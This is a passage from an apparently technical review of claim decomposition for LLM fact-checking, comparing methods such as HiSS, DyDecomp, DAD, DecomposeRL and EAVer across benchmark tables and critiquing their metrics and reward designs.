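Without the reasoning check, ReflectFact scores about the same as BiDeV on HoVer and only one point above a single model call on 4-hop claims. The check adds the other 3.8 points of its lead on those claims. A single call followed by a similar check might gain as much, but Zhao's team didn't test that. They also didn't compare running costs, though their description implies that ReflectFact makes at least ten calls for a claim with one hidden name and two sub-questions.

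Zhao's table includes a result for a single GPT-4o-mini call, which Zheng and Lee's table lacks. Both papers used the same 4,000 HoVer claims. The single call scored 76.7 on two-hop claims, 73.1 on three-hop claims and 68.9 on four-hop claims. In Zheng and Lee's table, the FActScore pipeline, which splits claims, scored 79.0, 68.1 and 62.5 with the same model. Splitting was therefore about two points ahead on two-hop claims and about six points behind on four-hop claims. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different prompts.

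### When splitting pays

Hu and colleagues tested whether the effect of splitting depends on the verifier and the length of the text. They used three ways of splitting and three verifiers: AlignScore (an older model with 355 million parameters), MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o-mini. The evidence came from Wikipedia for the WiCE dataset and from Google for FELM. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
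|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (single sentences) | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM (ChatGPT answers) | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On WiCE, two of the three splits raised the weak verifier's score by about two points, and all three lowered the strong verifier's score by three to nine points. On FELM, which has longer answers, two of the splits helped MiniCheck-7B slightly. GPT-4o-mini gained two points with the VeriScore split, which produced about five parts per answer, and lost seven with the FActScore split, which produced almost nine.

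Splitting raised MiniCheck-7B's F1 on FELM from 48 to about 68, mainly by making the verifier more willing to accept answers. The share of supported answers it accepted rose from 38% to between 77% and 81%. The team describe the rise in F1 as a large improvement, which is misleading. Judging from the recall figures, 99 of the 184 answers are supported, so a program that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70. In a later test on Bing Chat answers, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found the same problem in DyDecomp, a decomposer trained by reinforcement learning. Its F1 was 67.6, but it recognised only 8% of the unsupported answers, and its balanced accuracy was about 51%.

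Hu's team explain the mixed results with their trade-off formula, under which splitting helps only if the verifier's higher accuracy on short parts outweighs the errors from bad splits and extra searches. A weak verifier has more to gain, as the earlier worked example showed, while a strong one may gain nothing. Under the same assumptions (four parts, a 5% chance that a search misleads the verifier, and 5% bad splits), a verifier that judges 90% of whole claims correctly scores 85.5% without splitting. With splitting, it would score only 77% even if it judged every part perfectly, because the bad splits and extra searches would lose more accuracy than the better judgments would gain.

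To see how length affects the result, the team joined claims from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine claims, then told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of parts. The table shows some of their results as F1 on a 100-point scale.

| Claims in the text | Not split | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | 6 parts | 9 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 92 | 89 | 85 |
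| 3 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 79 |
| 5 | 75 | 81 | 86 | 86 | 83 | 79 |
| 7 | 70 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 76 |
| 9 | 62 | 66 | 67 | 67 | 73 | 62 |

Splitting a text that contains only one claim lowers the score. For longer texts, the score rises at first and then falls as the number of parts grows. With five claims, the best split scores 11 points higher than no split. At every length, the best score comes from using no more parts than there are claims. Most fact-checking datasets contain single sentences, so they mostly cover the cases where splitting helps least.

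Comparisons within a row are fair because the texts are the same. The drop in F1 down each column is harder to interpret because a text counts as unsupported if any of its claims is refuted. Longer texts are therefore less often supported, and this alone can lower F1.

Unless its error terms are measured, the formula can explain almost any result afterwards, because any gain can be put down to small errors and any loss to large ones. It also treats extra searches only as a source of error. ProgramFC found more of the right paragraphs by searching at each step, and with one program its gain over FLAN-T5 on FEVEROUS was four points in the open-book setting but only one point with gold evidence. A more complete formula would include a term for the evidence that only a separate search can find.

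Akhter and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-14B, splitting claims clearly helped only when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label. Chungkham's team found that adding sub-questions to sampled chains of thought slightly reduced performance.

### Tests with newer models

No published comparison on news, political or Wikipedia claims appears to use a model from the second half of 2026. Zhao's team published in 2026, but most of their systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The closest test with recent models covers a different kind of claim.

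*PremiseCheck* (2026) compares two ways of checking peer-review comments against the scientific paper under review. One gives the whole comment and the paper to GPT-5.5. The other uses a language model to split the comment into premises, which a small verifier then checks against the paper. Each method is scored on the chance that it ranks a correct comment above an incorrect one. With Kev-27B as the verifier and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna or Nemotron Super 3 splitting the comments, the split method was no worse than GPT-5.5, within a margin of three points. Using weaker models to split the comments lost two to six points.

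Splitting reduced the cost in this test when a small model checked the parts. The three good decomposers cost between 6% and 17% of what the same models would have cost to judge the whole comment. The saving probably arises because the small verifier reads the paper and the large model reads only the comment. When GPT-5.5 both split the comments and checked the premises, the pipeline cost 3.1 times as much as judging whole comments and was no more accurate than with a small verifier.

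*MedSNIP* (2026) compares parts of different sizes. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, groups of related medical facts scored 0.045 to 0.099 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than single facts written by experts. The size of the gain depended on which model did the grouping. The test covers 276 entries and doesn't include judging the whole answer at once, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 needs any splitting. It suggests that very small parts are a poor choice even for a strong verifier.

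Grouping single facts into larger parts reduces the number of checks but adds a model call. When GPT-5.4 did the grouping, the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking single facts. When the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B did it, the process cost 34.1% less.

### The results side by side

Of the scores below, those from *MiniCheck* and Hu's team are balanced accuracy, and Zhang and Gao's are F1 calculated as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The rest are macro-F1. Each row compares two ways of checking the same claims, but scores in different rows are not comparable.

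| Test | Model | Evidence | Claims | Whole claim | Split | Cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | FLAN-T5; Codex writes the program | gold | HoVer, 4-hop | 58.1 | 65.7 | one Codex call, then one FLAN-T5 call for most steps |
| Zhang and Gao | GPT-3.5 | web search | 200 Snopes claims | 49.2 | 53.9 | about 4.7 questions and 1.2 searches per claim |
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 | supplied documents | sentences, mostly by language models | 75.3 | 75.6 | $212 instead of $107 |
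| Zheng and Lee | GPT-4o whole, GPT-4o-mini split | gold | six tests | 74.5 | 68.7 | tens of calls per claim |
| Zheng and Lee | MiniCheck-7B | gold | five tests | 73.3 | 65.7 | a call to split, then one check per part |
| Hu and colleagues | MiniCheck-7B | Wikipedia search | WiCE sentences | 80.0 | 76.8 | about three searches instead of one |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Google search | FELM answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | about five searches instead of one |
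| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | gold | HoVer, 4-hop | 68.9 | 66.0 (HiSS), 73.7 (ReflectFact) | several calls, and more with re-checking |
| *PremiseCheck* | GPT-5.5 whole; newer decomposers and Kev-27B split | the paper under review | peer-review comments | reference score | no worse, within 3 points | 6 to 17% of the decomposer's cost for the whole comment |

The table uses the best-scoring of the three splits from Hu's team. This slightly favours splitting, because someone choosing a system would have to pick the split before seeing the scores.

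In many of these tests, the model that checks the whole claim judges it without writing out a chain of thought. MiniCheck-7B returns only a score, while GPT-4 in the *MiniCheck* test and GPT-4o-mini in Zhao's test gave a verdict directly. These results therefore compare splitting with direct judgement, and chain-of-thought reasoning could do better or worse than that.

Few tests compare splitting claims with chain-of-thought reasoning on the same model and with evidence. In Zhang and Gao's test, GPT-3.5 did better with splitting, though it also had more searches when it split claims. In Serafeimidi's test, GPT-4o-mini did better on PolitiFact claims with a chain-of-thought prompt than with a splitting prompt. *PremiseCheck* comes closest to a current test, because it had GPT-5.5 both judge whole comments and check their separate premises, but it covers only peer reviews.

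## Designs that combine splitting with a single chain

A system can list a claim's parts inside a chain of thought, or use the verdicts that follow to learn how to split claims. Adaptive best-of-N, which uses sub-questions to learn which claims are hard, and ReflectFact, which re-checks its own reasoning steps, partly combine the two approaches. Five other designs, dating from 2023 to September 2026, combine them more thoroughly.

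### A prompt that splits, asks and searches

Zhang and Gao built HiSS as a single prompt for GPT-3.5 with four worked examples. The model writes everything in one continuous text, and a program interrupts it only to fetch evidence.

1. The model lists the sub-claims it will check. If the claim is simple, it writes that it will not split it.
2. It writes a question about the first sub-claim. The program pauses it there and adds "Tell me if you are confident to answer the question or not."
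3. If the model writes "yes", it answers from memory. If it writes "no", the program sends the question to Google and pastes the top snippet into the text as the answer, skipping results from fact-checking sites.
4. The model asks a further question or moves to the next sub-claim.
5. After the last sub-claim, it chooses a rating with all the questions and answers in its input.

One test claim stated that 57% of US federal spending goes to the military and 1% to food and agriculture. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model repeated both figures, attributed them to the Congressional Budget Office and answered "true". HiSS split the claim in two and reached the verdict "false". The model was confident about military spending and wrote, correctly, that defence takes about a sixth of the budget. It was not confident about food, and the search returned a figure of about 5% for food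 assistance alone.

The confidence question saves a lot of searching. On 200 Snopes claims, the model answered 690 of its 934 questions from memory. Searching for every question would have raised F1 by only one point, while never searching lowered it to 49.8. The model's "yes" was therefore a fairly good sign that it didn't need to search, at least for claims old enough to be in its training data. However, one of the worked examples sets a bad precedent. It asks whether official records show that a man worked as a crayon moulder at Crayola, and the sample answer is a confident "Yes", given without consulting any records.

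HiSS mostly fixes the two faults that Zhang and Gao targeted. Among 40 of its wrong verdicts, it had skipped a necessary point in 13% and invented a fact in 5%, far less often than an ordinary chain of thought did. At least 82% therefore had neither fault, and the paper doesn't explain what went wrong in those. One likely cause is the final rating, since the model weighs the answers without any rule.

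### Learning when to split

HiSS uses the same worked examples no matter how badly a claim is split. DyDecomp, the trained decomposer by Lu and colleagues, instead learns from the verifier's feedback through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those with higher rewards.

The system keeps a list of statements, which at first contains only the original text. A small network with 4.73 million parameters decides whether to split the next statement. If the decision is to split, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divides the statement in two and both halves go on the list. The process ends when there is no statement left on the list that the network would split. Neither the Llama model nor the verifier changes during training.

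The reward is the gain in the verifier's confidence, where confidence is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false":

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

reward = average confidence in the new parts − confidence in the old statement

Suppose the verifier gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, so its confidence is 0.4. After the split, it gives one part a 95% chance (confidence 0.9) and the other a 20% chance (confidence 0.6). The average confidence is now 0.75, and the reward is the increase, 0.35. Lu's team chose this measure because nobody had labelled the new parts as true or false. The drawback is that the network gets the same reward when the verifier is confidently wrong.

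DyDecomp's experiments show that raising confidence doesn't always raise accuracy. With a Llama 3 verifier, DyDecomp raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over four other ways of splitting, on texts with two or four facts. It also raised accuracy by 12 points on texts from the search chatbot PerplexityAI. The paper's abstract presents the accuracy gain as an average over all the datasets, but on ChatGPT texts only confidence rose. On ChatGPT texts with four facts, DyDecomp with retrieved evidence was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the other four methods.

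Lu and colleagues blame the verifier, which they think was too weak for the harder ChatGPT texts. The strict "and" rule suggests another explanation. When the verifier had no evidence, six of the eight comparison runs on the four-fact ChatGPT texts scored exactly 83.5%, which is probably the score for rejecting every text. The repeated score on the PerplexityAI texts is 39.2%, so most of those texts are probably true. A method that splits less gives the verifier fewer chances to reject a text, so it will gain accuracy where most texts are true and lose it where most are false, even if the verifier is no better at judging individual claims.

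### Learning how to split

DyDecomp learns only when to split, and the Llama model still splits in its usual way. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* presents a system called DAD that trains the decomposer itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one call per sentence, the model picks out the checkable part, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, names any relationships such as cause or time order, and then writes the sub-claims. The splitting is therefore a chain of thought, but a separate verifier still judges each sub-claim.

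The third step guards against the lost connections that spoil many splits, and the second helps with names. VeriScore's prompt, run on the same small model, turned a sentence about Harrison Ford's parents into the statement that his father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. The verifier then rejected the original sentence, which was true. DAD's version correctly identified Dorothy as his mother.

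Training had two stages. The small model first imitated 13,700 splits written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. It then went through group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several versions of the same output (eight here), each version gets a score, and training makes the above-average versions more likely. The score adds up three rewards:

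- A format reward checks that a program can read the output.
- A verifier reward sends the sub-claims through search and verification and compares the result with the correct label.
- A checklist reward comes from a larger model, which checks, for example, whether someone could search for evidence with the sub-claim alone.

The verifier reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's scores for the parts and y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. If three parts score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, p is 0.62, and the reward is 0.86 if the sentence is true and 0.61 if it is false. Unlike DyDecomp's reward, this one falls when the verifier is confidently wrong.

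The table compares the two trained decomposers with VeriScore's prompt. It gives the average number of parts on some of the test sets, then the averages over all six.

| | VeriScore prompt | DyDecomp | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, single sentences from PerplexityAI | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Parts, longer passages from ChatGPT | 5.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Parts, FELM answers | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Parts, Bing Chat answers | 28.0 | 1.7 | 30.7 |
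| Parts, average of six tests | 8.33 | 1.66 | 8.14 |
| Macro-F1, average of six tests | 69.8 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

DAD leads VeriScore by two points on average and scored higher on four of the six tests. Without the Bing Chat test, where DAD scored 59.2 and VeriScore 52.0, the lead is about one point. DAD's developers copied VeriScore's score on that test from Hu's paper, which used a similar setup, instead of running VeriScore themselves. The DAD prompt with no training averaged 69.2, so training added 2.6 points on average, although it slightly lowered the score on FELM.

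### Why the best number of parts differs

DyDecomp averaged 1.66 parts per text and DAD about eight, mainly because they start from different units. DAD cuts a long answer into sentences and splits each one, so an answer with many sentences always produces many parts. DyDecomp receives the whole answer and can leave it unsplit. DAD's average was also raised by one of its six tests, the Bing Chat answers, which averaged 31 parts, while the other five averaged between two and five.

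The rewards also conflict. A version of DAD trained with the format and verifier rewards but without the imitation stage or the checklist wrote 1.5 parts per PerplexityAI sentence instead of 2.4, and 3.4 per FELM answer instead of 5.2. It did nearly as well on PerplexityAI sentences, which resemble its training data (72.7 against 73.2), but worse on FELM (64.9 against 67.2). A reward that depends only on the verifier seems to favour larger parts, which work less well on unfamiliar text.

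DyDecomp probably stopped splitting too early, so it would be wrong to conclude that some verifiers work best with 1.66 parts and others with eight. Lu's team had found that their Llama 3 verifier was most confident when each statement contained one fact. If DAD's split of a Bing Chat answer is about right, each of DyDecomp's 1.7 parts contained roughly 18 facts, more than the 16 in the longest texts it had trained on. With parts that size, a search is unlikely to find the one passage that contradicts a detail, which fits DyDecomp's poor record on the unsupported Bing Chat answers.

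Some of DAD's 5.8-point lead over DyDecomp may also come from the difference in verifiers, because DyDecomp ran with its original Llama 3 verifier and DAD ran with MiniCheck-7B.

DAD also depends on the verifier it was trained with. With a different verifier, ClearCheck-8B, it scored 18.7 instead of 59.2 on the Bing Chat answers, because ClearCheck often rejects claims and had about 30 chances to do so in each answer. Better splitting also doesn't correct the verifier's own mistakes. One test sentence stated that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team". DAD produced the sub-claim that he was on loan from the national team, which is impossible in football, and MiniCheck accepted it.

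### Questions that have to change the verdict

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) drops the separate verifier and trains Qwen2.5-7B to split and check a claim in one trace. The model lists the sub-claims, writes a question, answers it from the evidence supplied, identifies what is still unresolved and writes the next question. It can answer "I don't know". It ends with a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".

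The training method is the same as DAD's, but with seven rewards. They cover the format, the final verdict, the number of questions, repetition between questions, and the quality of each question and answer. One reward tests whether a larger model, Qwen3-32B, can reach the right verdict from the answers alone, without the evidence. The necessity reward tests whether each question was useful.

When Roy Dipta's team asked the larger model to rate each question's relevance, it gave almost every question about 0.9 out of 1, even those that had led to a wrong verdict. The team instead removes one answer at a time and has the larger model judge the claim again from the remaining answers.

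| Verdict from all the answers | Verdict without this answer | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1 (necessary) |
| right | right | ½ (redundant) |
| wrong | wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| wrong | right | −1 (harmful) |

The whole trace gets the score of its worst question, so a harmful question can't hide behind several good ones.

For the claim that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model generated three questions, on who wrote the first book, who wrote the second, and whether the author won the prize. The answers were George Orwell for both books and no for the prize, so the claim is refuted. Without the answer about the prize, the larger model would have only the books' authorship and would have to choose "not enough information", which counts as wrong, so that question scores 1. Without the answer about either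 one of the books, it could still refute the claim, because the remaining answers show that Orwell wrote the other book and never won. The two book questions therefore score ½ each, and so does the trace. If the model had also generated a question about whether Orwell ever won a literary award, and the answer "yes" had misled the larger model into accepting the claim, removing that answer would restore the right verdict and the question would score −1.

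By this rule, all four questions about the 1956 Republican platform are necessary, because every part of a true claim must be confirmed. If the platform had opposed the minimum wage, only that question would be necessary and the other three would score ½. The reward therefore favours thorough questioning of true claims and a few targeted questions about false ones. A question about whether the list of policies gives a fair picture of the platform would count as redundant, because leaving it out wouldn't change a true-or-false verdict.

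Roy Dipta's team trained the model on 5,464 claims from 14 datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. Every method in the table uses the same 7-billion-parameter model and receives the evidence. The scores are balanced accuracy, and the final column is the average of the two before it.

| Method | Nine familiar benchmarks | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Average of the two unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
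| Direct answer | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| HiSS | 81.1 | 58.3 | 75.7 | 67.0 |
| ProgramFC | 77.3 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 69.8 |

DecomposeRL has the best averages, 2.6 points ahead of a direct answer on the familiar benchmarks and 1.3 points ahead of the chain-of-thought prompt on the unfamiliar ones. The 1.3-point gain comes entirely from CoverBench, a test with long evidence, and is smaller than it looks. The paper states that neither unfamiliar benchmark contributed to the training data, but its list of training sources includes 1,069 claims from the other one, LLM-AggreFact, so only CoverBench is properly unfamiliar.

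The other rows compare splitting with chain-of-thought prompting on the same model and evidence. All eight untrained or separately trained splitting methods that the team tested, including HiSS and ProgramFC, scored below the plain chain-of-thought prompt on both averages. Splitting inside one trace helped here only after training.

The necessity reward seems to matter mainly on difficult claims. Training without it left the familiar average almost unchanged, at 86.2, but lowered the CoverBench score from 62.5 to 53.9. But this is one training run, and CoverBench scores also ranged from 54 to 63, with no steady trend, when the team varied how many training claims had labels. With labels on only 10% of the claims, the model still scored 84.6 and 69.7.

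DecomposeRL's trace can look orderly even when an intermediate answer is wrong. One CoverBench claim states that three of the five highest-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American. The evidence lists four Americans, but the model missed Davis Love III, in fifth place, and answered "supported" with 99.8% confidence. A reader can find the mistake by checking the trace's second answer against the list, which would not be possible with a verdict alone. But the verdict does not have to follow from the answers, and the system does not search for evidence. It also has no "not enough evidence" verdict, so even if the deciding answer is "I don't know", it must judge the claim supported or unsupported.

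### Searching only when unsure

EAVer makes search part of the trace again. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zheng and Lee, built it to check long answers written by language models rather than claims made in public. Such an answer may contain dozens of claims about a few people or events, so pipelines that check every claim separately keep searching for the same things.

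EAVer is a single model that checks an answer in one continuous text. It first lists the claims and gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a key naming its main subject. Claims about Einstein's prize, birthplace and nationality would all have the key "einstein" and form one group. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it runs one search for the whole group, writes a one-line memo of the useful evidence and judges all the group's claims. The memo stays in the text, so later judgements can use it too.

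The team gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, the correct labels and had it write example runs, of which they kept 1,447. They then trained smaller models to imitate these runs without the labels. The best version uses Qwen3-8B.

In a preliminary test, EAVer used 3.4 searches per response, while pipelines that search for each claim used 36 to 104. Between 24% and 67% of the links those pipelines found were repeats, compared with 0.3% for EAVer. VeriFastScore, a pipeline that searches once per sentence, came closest to EAVer, with 15.6 searches in the main test compared with EAVer's 3.1.

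The main test used two datasets. One comes with VeriFastScore and resembles EAVer's training data. The other is FaStFact-Bench, which people labelled and which EAVer had not trained on. The false-support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system marks as supported.

| System | Searches per response | VeriFastScore data, macro-F1 | VeriFastScore data, false support | FaStFact-Bench, macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench, false support |
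|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3 | 74.2% | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 56.6% | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55.5% | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |

All six models that worked without search accepted most of the unsupported claims in the VeriFastScore data. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but still accepted 69%. On FaStFact-Bench it accepted 42%, and its macro-F1 was higher than that of any search pipeline, though those pipelines ran on GPT-4.1. The strongest model, relying on memory, therefore screened out unsupported claims poorly on one dataset and fairly well on the other. These acceptance rates can overstate how many false claims the models accept, because "unsupported" includes details that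 the evidence merely fails to confirm, some of which may be true.

Even EAVer accepted about four in ten unsupported claims in the VeriFastScore data, slightly more than the VeriFastScore pipeline did. A further round of training that corrected only the verdict words, not the searches, reduced the rate for one version of EAVer from 38.5% to 34.2%.

The macro-F1 scores also call for some caution. Each system extracts its own claims, and the team scored only those worded closely enough to match a claim in the dataset, so the systems are not all scored on the same claims. EAVer's prompt also includes the approximate number of checkable claims in the response, which a real user would not know.

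The full EAVer system used 4.1 searches on FaStFact-Bench. Removing one component at a time raised this to 6.4 without grouping, 5.7 without memos and 7.7 without the confidence check. Removing the confidence check also lowered macro-F1 from 74.1 to 72.2, so the extra searches didn't improve the verdicts.

EAVer's confidence is still an imperfect guide to its accuracy. On the VeriFastScore data, it judged 85% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 80% of its low-confidence ones and 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues think the middle group does worst because familiar topics lead to vague queries. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can confuse the two years. The high-confidence errors are harder to fix, because the model doesn't search for evidence on those claims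 unless another claim in the group is in doubt.

EAVer's savings would be modest on a typical public claim, which has only a few parts. The four sub-claims about the 1956 platform would share one key, so EAVer would run at most one search instead of four. Like any search for a whole claim, that search would tend to favour pages that repeat the claim.
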